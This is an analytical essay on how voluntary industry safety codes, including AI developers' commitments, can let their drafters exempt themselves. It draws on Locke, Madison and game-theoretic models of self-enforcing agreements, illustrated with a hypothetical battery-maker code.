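# Self-exemption and asymmetric obligations in voluntary industry safety commitments

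## How a voluntary code can let its own authors off

A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that firms adopt without being legally required to. Chemical makers and clothing chains have such codes, and AI developers have been signing them since 2023. The firms that a code binds often help write it, and they can word a duty so that it weighs less on them than on others, sometimes with good reason.

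In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined a law for the companies that build the most capable AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a new model, each company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a critical reply, compares the two numbers. The gap between them could be called self-exemption, but the 14 days could also be called an early step towards a rule that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. The terms need to be defined before anyone can judge the case.

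### Why firms write codes

Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, points out that "industry code of conduct" has no settled meaning in law. People use it both for a trade association's statement of ideals, with no effective enforcement, and for rules that a legislature has enacted. Industry Canada's *Summary of the Symposium on Voluntary Codes* (1996), the record of a Canadian government conference, defines a voluntary code more narrowly, as a set of standardized written commitments, drafted outside legislation and "applied in a consistent manner by all signatories". Even-handedness is therefore part of the definition. Read strictly, the definition would exclude any code that spares its own authors. Hardly anyone reads it so strictly, and a code can apply consistently while requiring different things of different firms.

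Industry Canada's *Voluntary Codes and the Consumer Interest* (1996) calls "voluntary" "something of a misnomer". Firms typically write codes in response to a threat, such as a new law, a consumer boycott or pressure from competitors. Canadian forestry companies set up a certification system largely because they feared that Europeans would stop buying their wood. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) recounts that American chemical makers launched a programme in 1989 in the hope of repairing the industry's reputation. AI developers also have positive reasons to make voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) mentions the freedom to try different ways of meeting a commitment and the convenience of using one approach across countries with different laws.

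A code may also head off a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, in which they gave each group information about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. That condition bears on how firms write codes. A drafter who wants to hold off a law needs almost everybody's signature, and the cheapest way to collect signatures is to demand little, or to make exceptions for whoever is reluctant. (The experiments concerned environmental rules. How far the result carries over to AI is a guess.)

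### Four things to ask of any code

A code's drafters are all the parties with real influence over its wording, credited or not. Industry Canada gives the example of a tobacco industry code on cigarette advertising, which came about with "virtually no third party involvement". Participants at the 1996 symposium broadly agreed that codes need an open process, and many wanted consumer groups involved from the outset. Industry Canada adds in its summary that the firms launching a code should probably pay for those groups' time, since the groups can't afford to sit on every committee. It also notes the worry that the money could buy them off.

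A code's scope clause formally defines whom the code binds by stating which firms, models or activities it covers. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Compliance and monitoring*, guidance from an Australian state agency, recommends measuring coverage by comparing the number of signatories with the number of firms that could have signed. This count is useful, but it can easily overstate coverage. A firm can sign a code whose scope clause leaves out its main product, which raises the count but adds very little coverage.

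Third-party verification means that someone the firm does not control checks its compliance. Industry Canada describes an example among Australian fruit juice makers, where a manufacturer that doubts the purity of a rival's juice can have an independent laboratory test it. For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models once they are in use, argues that technical proofs of compliance are meaningless without a trusted outside verifier, and that voluntary governance alone cannot run such a system. That last claim would be too strong if applied to codes in general. The clothing chain The Gap wrote labour standards for its suppliers and, after public pressure but without a statute, agreed to let third parties help monitor them.

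Last, a code can let its authors off through weak or uneven penalties. Consumer Affairs Victoria lists penalties with real consequences for a firm, including corrective advertising, fines and expulsion from the industry association. The AI codes mostly lack these. According to *Beyond Training*, self-regulation by AI companies relies on reputation, contracts and pressure from one party on another for enforcement. A penalty can also affect members unequally without the code's text showing it. Expulsion is a real threat to a small member that needs the code's logo, but presumably less of one to a founding member whose departure would make the code collapse. Industry Canada (1998) cautioned that voluntary codes may not be enough on their own where non-compliance could harm health, safety or the environment, the kind of harm AI safety codes are meant to prevent.

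### What counts as self-exemption

An asymmetric obligation is a duty that falls more heavily on some parties than on others, whether or not the difference is justified. Self-exemption is narrower. It occurs when a code's drafter is released, by wording or by practice, from a duty that the code places on others in the same position. The Gap wrote labour standards that apply to factories and not to The Gap, so the obligation is asymmetric. It would be self-exemption only if The Gap ran factories of its own and left them out, because a shop is not in the same position as a factory.

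Most disputes are over the words "same position". A small firm whose products pose less risk is in a different position from a large one, and a code that spares it a costly test may be fair, even if the small firm helped draft it. The lower risk justifies the lighter duty, but small size alone does not, because a company with ten employees can make something dangerous.

Breach differs from self-exemption by wording. A firm that promises to publish its test results and then doesn't has broken a duty that still stands, and anyone can show this by comparing its conduct with the text. If the wording exempts the firm, it has complied and there is no breach to show. A drafter can also be exempt in practice, whatever the text says, if the code's administrators punish everyone else's breaches but regularly overlook the drafter's.

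Self-exemption is hypocrisy less often than people think. Hypocrisy is a gap between what someone professes and what they do, and it doesn't require a code. An executive who urges all companies to publish their tests, has signed nothing, and publishes nothing may well be a hypocrite, but has no duty to be exempt from. A drafter can also exempt itself without hypocrisy, by writing the exception in plain view and defending it openly.

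A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a duty if specified others accept it too. A firm that says "We will wait 60 days if our three largest rivals do" has no duty to wait yet, but neither do its rivals, so it has not exempted itself from a rule that binds them. The condition must be achievable, though, because a firm that will act only once every developer on earth has signed is in effect refusing.

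### Six forms

Suppose the makers of home batteries agree on a fire safety code. Its main requirement is that an outside laboratory test each new model before it goes on sale. The largest maker, an invented company called Alder, does most of the drafting. Here are six ways Alder could end up with less to do than the other makers.

- Scope clause: the code covers batteries "for wall mounting", and Alder's stand on the floor.
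- Threshold, a number above which a duty applies: testing starts at 10,000 units of a model per year, and Alder sells 60,000 batteries a year as eight models of 7,500 each.
- Competitor clause, which lets a firm relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable product with weaker ones: a maker may skip the test if a rival sells a similar battery untested, and only Alder has such a rival.
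- Freedom to revise: Alder, as founding member, may change its own testing plan with a week's notice, while everyone else needs a two-thirds vote.
- Discretionary wording: makers will use an outside laboratory "where appropriate", and Alder, the only one with a laboratory in-house, decides that it isn't.
- A duty nobody checks: all makers must keep records on where their cells come from, but the inspectors visit only importers, and Alder doesn't import.

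Only one of these clauses mentions Alder's special status, and a careful drafter would have avoided even that. The rest read as neutral. Their effect depends on facts outside the text, such as how Alder divides its product range or where the inspectors go. Reading a code closely is therefore not enough to find an exemption, because the reader also needs to know what the drafter was making and selling when it wrote the code.

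Each of the six forms also has a legitimate use. Thresholds spare low-risk firms paperwork. Industry Canada recommends freedom to revise because the first version of a code will contain mistakes that the people running it need to be able to correct. Even "where appropriate" can be defended, since no drafter foresees every case. Finding one of these forms in a code is therefore only a reason to look further.

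### The substitution test

One test of an exemption clause is whether the firm that drafted it would still find its own reason for the clause persuasive if it and a rival swapped products, size and laboratories. Nobody can observe that swap, and the drafter will always say that it would have signed. The firm's past statements about other firms' exemptions, or the rules it has asked legislators to impose on its competitors, are better evidence.

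An exception can be defensible even when it benefits only the company that drafted it. Alder's code exempts from the outside test any battery whose chemistry does not burn in a standard flame trial, with the trial results made public. At the time of writing, only Alder sells such a battery. If a rival sold the fireproof battery and Alder sold the ordinary kind, Alder would surely complain about the rival's advantage, but it would have trouble arguing that a fire test is worth running on something that doesn't catch fire. The exception is also open to any maker that switches chemistry. It would be harder to defend if Alder held a patent that kept the others out, although the complaint would then be more about the patent than about the clause.

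The other clause favors Alder, though it looks fair. It excuses all models already on sale on the day the code takes effect, and Alder has eight, while two newcomers have none. If Alder were the newcomer, waiting months for a laboratory slot while an established rival kept selling eight untested models, including one released last month, it probably wouldn't sign. Such clauses are common in ordinary law, and Alder's reason for this one is that batteries used in people's houses for years have a track record, so retesting them would be a waste. That reason doesn't cover last month's model, so the clause is broader than its justification, and the extra breadth is worth money to Alder, which drafted it. Excusing only models with five years of use and no fires would fix most of the problem.

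The test only compares firms with one another, so it doesn't show whether a duty is strict enough to protect the public. A clause that is equally lax for everybody can pass easily. If all the battery makers would be happy to skip testing, each would accept the clause even in another firm's position, although houses would burn down as a result.

### Locke and *The Federalist*

The worry that rule-makers will excuse themselves is much older than industry codes. In section 143 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke wrote that if the people who make the laws also carry them out, "they may exempt themselves from obedience to the laws they make", and may bend the law to their own advantage both in making it and in executing it. His warning covers exemption by wording and exemption by practice. Locke's remedy was to put the two powers in different hands, and to have lawmakers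 meet, legislate and then go home to live under the laws they had passed. He worried more about a standing assembly, because its members could come to think their interests were separate from everyone else's. Many voluntary codes are run by a permanent committee of founding firms, which looks rather like a standing assembly.

A less famous passage, in section 152, fits voluntary codes even better. Locke writes that a ruler who holds the executive power, and whose consent every law needs, is "no more subordinate than he himself shall think fit", which Locke expected to be very little. A company that can amend its own commitments whenever it likes is in much the same situation.

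A century later, defenders of the American constitution had to answer the charge that the new House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. In *The Federalist 57* (1788), James Madison replied, among other things, that the House could make no law that would not have its "full operation on themselves and their friends". (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but historians generally credit Madison.) Madison then asked what would stop the House from exempting itself. He cited no clause that forbade this, and relied on the nature of just laws and, above all, the vigilance of the American people. He warned that if they ever tolerated a law that did not bind the legislature, they would be ready "to tolerate any thing but liberty".

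Unlike a parliament's laws, a trade association's code binds only those who sign it, which is a partial defence of its exemptions. But the code also affects people who had little or no choice about it. The Gap's suppliers had to comply with its code as a term of their contracts, so their consent was fairly weak. People outside the industry never consented at all, and if the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are a guide, a code that nearly every firm has joined may make them less likely to ask for a law. They also lack Madison's remedy. Voters could remove House members who had exempted themselves at the next election, but the neighbours of a house with a faulty battery have no vote on who drafts the battery code.

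## What rational-choice theory predicts when the bound write the rules

Rational-choice theory assumes that each party pursues its own interest and expects the others to do the same. Real firms don't always behave this way, but the assumption is a good starting point because it shows how an uneven code can arise even if no firm is greedier than the rest.

In a simple example, five equal firms each decide whether to accept a restraint, such as an outside test before every product launch. Accepting costs a firm 3 (in millions a year) but gives all five firms 1 each, because customers trust the whole industry a little more. A firm therefore gets 1 for every firm that accepts, including itself, minus 3 if it accepts.

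| Firms bound | Each bound firm gets | Each exempt firm gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Without a code, no firm restrains itself. Whatever the other four do, a firm that skips the restraint saves 3 and forgoes 1, so it gains 2. All five reason this way and each gets 0, when each would have gotten 2 if all had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) sees the same structure, or parts of it, in international problems such as tuna fishing and the protection of the ozone layer.

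### Every firm wants to be the exception

If one of the five firms drafts a code that exempts itself, it gets 4, the best result in the table. The other four get 1 each, which is less than the 2 they would get under an even-handed code but more than the 0 they have now, so they sign. This satisfies what economists call the participation constraint, the requirement that each firm be at least as well off inside an agreement as outside it. Compared with the even-handed code, the exemption raises the drafter's payoff by 2 and lowers the others' combined payoff by 4, leaving the industry worse off by 2.

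The drafter can't go much further than exempting itself. If it also exempts another firm, the remaining three get 0 each and have no reason to sign. This limit applies because the code is voluntary. A law could hold two firms to the restraint at −1 each while exempting the other three.

A firm that wants to be exempt from a rule still has reason to campaign for it. Suppose a firm spends 0.5 on lobbying and meetings to persuade a rival to hold back, gains 1 from the rival's restraint, and would lose 2 by holding back itself. The firm then comes out ahead by persuading the rival without complying itself. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) distinguished complying from getting others to comply, and found that cooperation in pressing others was surprisingly robust compared with compliance itself. Heckathorn concluded that hypocrisy, "though universally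 maligned", may play a crucial transitional role in starting collective action and keeping it going.

None of the five firms will hold back alone, yet each would vote for a penalty that makes all five hold back, because that raises its payoff from 0 to 2. Firms that would each exempt themselves if they could can therefore still write a good code together. This also makes a firm's speeches in favor of strict rules poor evidence about whether it will exempt itself, since firms that would and firms that wouldn't both have reason to make them.

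### Why exactly one firm stays out

A drafter can exempt itself from a code by not joining it, without writing an exemption into the text. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyzes treaties that no third party can enforce and that countries are free to join or leave. Barrett notes that once the others cooperate, each country gains even more by free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit without contributing. Firms facing a voluntary code are in much the same position.

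An agreement of this kind holds together if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Assume that members hold back only when doing so leaves them strictly better off than having no code, and start with all five firms inside. If one leaves, the other four still get 1 each, so they carry on, and the leaver goes from 2 to 4. An agreement of five therefore falls apart. With four inside, a member that leaves brings the code down, because the remaining three would get 0 and give up. The leaver would drop from 1 to 0, so it stays. The firm outside has 4 and would get only 2 by joining, so it stays where it is too. With only three signatories the code lies idle, and any outsider can bring it to life by signing, which takes that outsider from 0 to 1. Four is thus the only size at which a working agreement is stable. (A dead letter with two signatories is stable as well, but only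 because no single firm can revive it.)

The exact number depends on the assumptions. If firms were willing to hold back for no gain, three members would be enough and two firms would stay out. If restraint cost 4.5 instead of 3, the code would need all five firms, and all five would join, for a gain of 0.5 each. Somewhat perversely, a code that is worth less to its members is harder to stay out of, because it needs more members to be worth having. Firms know that a very worthwhile code can survive without a few of them, so some can stay out.

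The problem gets worse with more firms. With fifty firms and the original costs and benefits, the stable agreement still has only four members. Each member gets 1 and each of the forty-six outsiders gets 4, whereas a code that bound all fifty firms would have given each of them 47. Barrett similarly concludes in the 1994 paper that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

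Since the five firms are identical, the model doesn't determine which one stays out. They all want to, and if two insist on it, both end up with 0. Game theorists call this kind of contest, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way, a game of chicken. Heckathorn (1996) treats it as a bargaining problem and gives the example of social movements that split into purists and pragmatists. The side that commits first usually wins, and drafting the text is one way to commit first. If the drafter exempts itself, each of the other four firms can accept the draft and get 1 or reject it and get 0. In the model, they always accept. Real executives might reject the draft out of annoyance, and experiments are a better guide to that than the model is.

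### All or nothing

A one-sentence clause can change this result by making the code take effect only if all five firms sign. A firm that refuses then gets 0 instead of 4, because its refusal cancels the code for everyone. Signing gives it 2, so all five firms sign. The participation constraint is the same as before, but the payoff from refusing is much lower.

An entry clause like this turns each signature into a conditional commitment, but the firms may not stick to the condition. Suppose four have signed and the fifth announces that it won't. Under the clause, the code doesn't take effect and the four get 0 each. But they could still get 1 each by striking out the clause and going ahead without the fifth. If the fifth firm expects them to do that, it will refuse to sign and wait for its 4. Barrett's second model, a game that countries repeat without end, excludes such threats by requiring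 that an agreement be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the parties must not be able to do better by dropping the punishment and starting again. The entry clause alone fails that requirement. It works only if the four can bind themselves to it, perhaps by making the code impossible to amend for some years, or if their pride is at stake.

The clause also gives every firm a veto, which does harm when the firms differ. Suppose restraint costs one of them 6 because its products are unusually hard to test. With all five bound it gets −1, so it refuses, and the other four lose a code that would have brought them 1 each. Exempting this firm is efficient, because its restraint would cost 6 and give the industry only 5, so the exemption raises the total payoff by 1. That is a decent argument for an asymmetric obligation. But every firm would like the others to believe that its own cost is 6, and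 usually only the firm itself knows its true cost.

A conditional promise can also let a firm look good without having to restrict itself. If everybody knows that the fifth firm will never sign, the other four can each promise to hold back once all five have signed, and none of them will ever have to. A firm that means its promise will at least try to persuade the fifth to sign.

### Writing rules before anyone knows who will need the exception

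The analysis so far has assumed that the drafter knows the exemption will apply to itself. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) examines what rules people would choose before they know which side of later decisions they will be on. A rule that lets a small group decide for everyone exposes each person to harm from decisions they opposed. A rule that requires nearly everyone's consent protects them better but makes agreement slow and difficult. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they will be in the winning group has a selfish reason to weigh both problems, no matter whom they affect.

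The same exercise applies to the five firms. Suppose the code will exempt one firm, chosen by some future fact such as whose new product is hardest to test. If each firm has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, each expects 4 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5, or 1.6. A code without any exemption gives each firm 2 for certain, so all five vote for that. A firm that puts its chance of getting the exemption at *q* expects 1 + 3*q*, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above one third. A drafter that already knows its own product plans is very confident of getting the exemption, so it would favor the clause.

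This is a reason to care about when firms write a code, as well as who writes it. A code that firms agree on early, before anyone's products fit the exceptions, should be more even-handed than one they write around existing products. So should a rule that will last for decades, since no firm can be sure what it will be selling by then. The calculation assumes that firms care only about the average result, and a cautious firm would like the gamble even less.

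In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), Buchanan and Congleton examine majority rule when people do know how a rule will affect them. They argue that unrestrained majorities will favor their own members at other people's expense, and they propose a "generality constraint", a constitutional ban on treating persons or groups differently. Their case rests partly on fairness but mainly on efficiency. The table shows this loss of efficiency on a small scale, with one exemption reducing the industry's total from 10 to 8.

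A drafting group gains less from exempting one of its members as the group gets larger. An exemption saves the group 3 and loses it 1 for each drafter, so a single firm gains 2, a pair gains 1, three drafters break even, and four lose. Industry-wide drafting should therefore produce fewer exemptions than drafting by one or two leading firms, even if the larger committee's members are no more public-spirited.

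A ban on unequal treatment is easier to state than to apply. In Cato Unbound's *Three Amendments* (2005), James Buchanan conceded that "scope for disagreement" would remain however such an amendment was worded, but thought that disputes over its application should not discredit the principle. The difficulty is serious for industry codes because a ban that applied only to explicit unequal treatment would allow the clause on wall-mounted batteries, which spared Alder without naming it.

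### Secret breach

Models of self-enforcing agreements mostly deal with who joins. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, also ask how members hold one another to their commitments.

Suppose that all five firms sign and one of them secretly skips its tests. It saves 3 but loses the 1 it would have gained from its own restraint, so it comes out ahead by 2. To deter it, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least 2. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a penalty of 4 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty must be 20. The harm to the other firms, 1 each and 4 in total, doesn't affect this calculation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) likewise argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that the punishment for violating a treaty must cost the violator at least what it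 could gain, and that whether it matches the damage to others matters for fairness but not for deterrence.

The drafters usually choose both numbers. In the basic model, they would choose numbers that make enforcement work, since that raises every firm's payoff from 0 to 2. But inspection costs money, and if it costs more than 2 per firm, the drafters are better off without it.

Firms writing their own code have a stronger reason to keep enforcement weak when the benefit of restraint goes mostly to the public. Suppose that each firm's restraint brings every firm in the industry only 0.5, and that the rest of the benefit goes to people who live near the factories. Full compliance now leaves each firm with 2.5 − 3, or −0.5. The firms may still want a code, because signing one can calm customers or delay a law. But they want to sign it without practicing restraint, and a low chance of detection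 with a small penalty lets them do so. This can happen without cynical planning if each drafter simply finds the proposed inspections a bit excessive.

Uneven inspection can exempt one firm even when every firm has signed the same text. With the original numbers, a breach gains a firm 2, and the penalty here is 10. If inspectors catch a quarter of the breaches at four of the firms, the expected penalty for a breach there is 2.5, so those four comply. If they catch only a tenth of the breaches at the drafter, its expected penalty is 1, so it breaches and expects a payoff of 3 after the penalty, compared with 2 if it complied.

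Drafters who expect weak enforcement can ask for less, so a low penalty doesn't always lead to a high rate of breach. If they halve the restraint, so that it costs a firm 1.5 and gives every firm 0.5, the gain from a breach falls to 1. A penalty too weak to enforce the full restraint can then secure perfect compliance, but the industry gets only half the benefit.

Downs and colleagues address this problem in a reply to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues argue that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to school orchestras, which can make few mistakes after little rehearsal if they stick to easy pieces. They define a treaty's depth as how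 far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

They illustrate the argument with two states that start from tariffs of 100 percent and agree on equal cuts. If one state cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. Suspension for two periods is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact limit depends on their particular assumptions and matters less than the general pattern that deeper cuts are harder to enforce.

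The paper's historical evidence is suggestive. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where agreements did become deeper over time, enforcement also became stronger. Some arms treaties fit the theory poorly, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cuts look deep only in comparison with a Soviet system that no longer existed. That doesn't explain the treaty on intermediate-range missiles very well, since the two sides signed it in 1987, when the Soviet Union still existed. Downs and colleagues also admit that the whole argument "fizzles" if few regulatory problems are prisoner's dilemmas. Even so, their warning about compliance rates is hard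 to dismiss, because a report that every signatory has kept its promises means little without an estimate of what the signatories would have done otherwise.

### When the drafter wants the rule to bind everyone

Some drafters would turn down an exemption. Suppose one of the five firms already tests its products, so the code costs it only 0.5. It gets 4.5 if all five firms are bound, but only 4 if it alone is exempt.

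*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' production more expensive. This pays immediately, because the rival cuts its output and prices rise, and it pays even if the rival survives. Selling below cost to drive a rival out of business, by contrast, means losing money now in the hope of earning it back later. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless" to the firm behind it, and an industry-wide wage contract that hurt small, labor-intensive firms more than large, mechanized ones.

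Their model has a dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, and it gives a condition for when the strategy is sure to pay. If the dominant firm keeps its output fixed, a standard that raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) by *m* raises the market price by

*m* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)),

where *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* measures how strongly buyers respond to price and *f* how strongly the fringe does. The dominant firm gains if this price rise is larger than the increase in its own average cost. With half the market and both responses equal to 1, the price rises by a third of *m*. A standard that adds 3 to the small firms' marginal cost then pays the dominant firm as long as it adds less than 1 to its own average cost. When buyers have nowhere else to go, *e* is close to 0 and almost the whole of *m* passes into the price.

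Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* extends the idea to costs that don't depend on how much a firm sells. A flat-fee annual audit would be an example, since it is a much heavier burden for a firm with a thousand customers than for one with a million.

This kind of advantage is the reverse of self-exemption, because the drafter accepts the duty in full. Anyone who checks only whether the drafter has bound itself will find nothing wrong. The substitution test does better, since the drafter would probably dislike the standard if a rival owned the only test laboratory. But a strict standard may be cheap for a firm to meet because the firm was already careful, and standards are partly meant to reward that care. Salop and Scheffman's condition shows when a firm would profit from burdening its rivals, but not whether that was its motive.

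A voluntary code is also poorly suited to this purpose, because rivals can decline to sign. If the cost of the five-firm code rose from 3 to 5.5 for everyone but the drafter, the others would each get −0.5 and refuse. The drafter would then need someone, such as a large customer, an insurer or a legislature, to make the standard compulsory. A firm with low compliance costs should therefore want its own voluntary code to become law.

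### When the largest member carries most of the load

Small members of a group can also end up exempt. Olson and Zeckhauser's (1966) *An Economic Theory of Alliances* uses self-interest to explain why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defense than most of its NATO allies, which were closer to the Soviet army. Defense that deters a common enemy protects every ally, whoever pays for it. In the paper's example, Big Atlantis values defense more than its ally Little Atlantis does and would buy a good deal of it even if it stood alone. Once it has done so, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, and in the simplest version of the model it buys none.

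The five-firm version requires unequal benefits. Suppose each act of restraint brings the largest firm 4, because it has a famous name to protect, and each of the others 0.5. The large firm now holds back even if nobody else does, since it gains 4 at a cost of 3. The small firms don't, since even if all four held back together, each would gain only 2 at the same cost. If the large firm drafts the code, it would like to bind everyone, but the small firms won't sign unless it exempts or pays them. It might well pay, since it gains 4 from each small firm that holds back, and 2.5 is enough to cover that firm's loss.

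Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 1964 figures for fourteen NATO members. As it predicts, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defense. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly, and it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The United States spent the largest share, 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg the smallest, 1.7 percent. But Portugal, the second-smallest economy, came second at 7.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was also raising forces to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a purpose unrelated to NATO. They make a general exception for such private benefits, because a member contributes more when it gets something for itself by doing so. They make another exception for all-out war, when allies tend to keep up their own efforts however much the others do.

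Whether the theory applies to companies is less clear. Olson and Zeckhauser contrast alliances with industries. Allies usually want more members and lose when one of them falls, whereas a firm's competitors are better off if it goes bankrupt. An industry code involves both relationships, since the signatories share a reputation and compete for the same customers. A firm's size alone therefore doesn't predict what it will do. The largest firm should take on more than its share if the shared reputation matters more to it, and behave as Salop and Scheffman describe if taking customers from rivals matters more.

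Sometimes no firm, large or small, wants an exemption. Suppose the benefit appears only if all five hold back, perhaps because one bad accident anywhere would ruin the industry's name for everyone. A firm that exempts itself then gets 0, and if it holds back with the others it gets 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Heckathorn (1996) shows how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into one when the last contributions to a common good add much more than the early ones, because cooperating with everyone else is then worth more than free-riding. The firms still need to trust each other, because one that holds back while another doesn't loses 3. Each therefore needs good evidence about the others, so the firms themselves want verification.

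### The threat of a law

Firms may also bind themselves to avoid a law they would like less. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 1998; journal version 2000) models this as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether a law is worth the cost of organizing and lobbying for it. Then the firms produce and sell. To prevent the law, the firms have to cut just enough pollution that consumers decide lobbying isn't worth the cost.

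How much firms restrain themselves depends on how hard it is for consumers to organize. If it is very hard, no law is coming and the firms do nothing. As organizing gets easier, the firms have to do more to prevent a law. At some point it may become so easy that prevention costs too much, and the firms prefer to risk legislation. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that government help for consumer groups could backfire by removing the industry's reason to act.

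Firms free-ride here too. Any single firm would rather do nothing and let the lobbying begin than adopt the level of restraint that a united industry would choose. Firms can therefore forestall a law in fewer situations when they can't coordinate, and a code is one way to coordinate.

In the five-firm model, a threatened law can repair the entry clause. Suppose legislators will pass a law that lowers each firm's payoff by 3 unless all five hold back. The firm that stays out then gets 1 instead of 4, while joining gets it 2. The threat has the same effect as the all-or-nothing clause and is more believable, because the legislators don't lose 1 each by carrying it out. If four firms out of five would satisfy them, though, a firm can again gain by exempting itself. Full membership mattered a great deal in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, which gives some reason to expect a threat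 that requires all five. Nothing in those experiments suggests that people looked closely at what the companies had joined.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases in the United States of seventeen toxic chemicals that the government did not regulate at the time. These releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where two conservation groups had more members, which the researchers treat as a sign of how likely regulation was. Membership might depend on pollution, so they first predicted it from other facts about each state, including education and voting. This helps, but educated states could be cleaner for reasons unrelated to the threat of a law. Companies also had to start publishing their releases in this period, and embarrassment, rather than the threat of a law, may explain part of the fall.

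In the model, firms and consumers both do better under certain conditions than they would have done after a fight over a law. That result assumes that the voluntary cuts are binding, for instance because the firm has built them into its machinery. It does not cover a promise that a firm can withdraw after the legislature has moved on. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) add that a government may sponsor a voluntary program because political opposition has made a stronger measure impossible. In that case there is little threat behind the program, and firms have less reason to accept costly terms.

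### Escape clauses that deepen an agreement

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that an escape clause can make an agreement stronger. Governments that sign trade agreements don't know how much pressure for protection they will later face from their own industries. A rigid agreement may break down the first time that pressure is strong. If a government can suspend its promise for a while, accept a penalty and then return, the agreement survives. Governments will also sign deeper agreements if they know they can suspend their promises temporarily.

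Whether an escape clause works depends on its price. Suppose a firm gains 2 by skipping restraint in an ordinary year and 8 in a crisis, which comes about once every ten years. If escape is priced at 4, the firm complies in ordinary years, pays to escape in the crisis, and then returns to compliance. At a price of 1, it escapes every year and the code is worthless. At 12, escape isn't worth the price even in a crisis, so the firm cheats or quits. The price must also stay below the value of future membership to the firm, or the firm will do better by leaving for good.

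Rosendorff and Milner point out that no outside enforcer is needed to make a government offer a concession in return for an escape. The government makes the concession openly, for example by lowering another trade barrier, and the others tolerate the lapse because they may want the same favor one day. Someone must still check that it made the concession. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study the harder case in which only the government concerned knows how much pressure it is under. If escapes required no concession, every government would then have a reason to claim a crisis every year.

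Trade practice fits the claim about price fairly well. Antidumping rules let a country protect an industry by alleging that foreign goods are unfairly cheap, and using them usually costs less than using the formal escape clause, which requires compensation. Governments worldwide used antidumping rules more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001, while the American escape clause produced 92 cases between 1975 and 1990. The comparison is rough because only the first figure is worldwide.

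The same history also supports a more cynical reading, that a powerful drafter simply wanted an exit for itself. The United States introduced the first safeguard clause in 1947, and the international version followed American practice, largely because the United States insisted. It is also among the main users of such clauses. Rosendorff and Milner suggest instead that democratic leaders need escapes more than others do because they are especially vulnerable to sudden pressure at home. Either explanation fits the history, and their model can't distinguish between them because it assumes identical countries that bargain over a single penalty for using the clause.

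An escape clause in a voluntary code should be judged by how much it burdens the firm that uses it. A firm invokes a competitor clause, for example, by pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards. If the firm has to announce the decision, publish its reasons and return to the old standard by a fixed date, using the clause carries a burden, though perhaps a small one. If the firm alone judges whether the condition holds and tells nobody, the burden is close to zero, and Rosendorff and Milner's theory predicts that the firm will use the clause whenever it is convenient.

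### Predictions to test against real codes

The theories differ on who will have the lightest obligations, mostly because they make different assumptions about costs and benefits. Those assumptions can often be checked against evidence, so the differing predictions can be tested.

- A drafter should exempt itself when the code would still be worth signing for everyone else. If the code would collapse without the drafter, the exemption should disappear.
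- Codes that one or two firms draft should contain more exemptions for their drafters than codes that most of the industry drafts.
- Exceptions that firms write around existing products should favor particular firms more than exceptions they agree on before anyone knows whose products will qualify.
- A firm that already meets the standard should want no exemption. It should ask for a strict, uniform rule, and preferably a compulsory one.
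- The firm with the most to lose from an industry scandal should do more than its share, and the lighter duties should go to firms with little reputation at stake.
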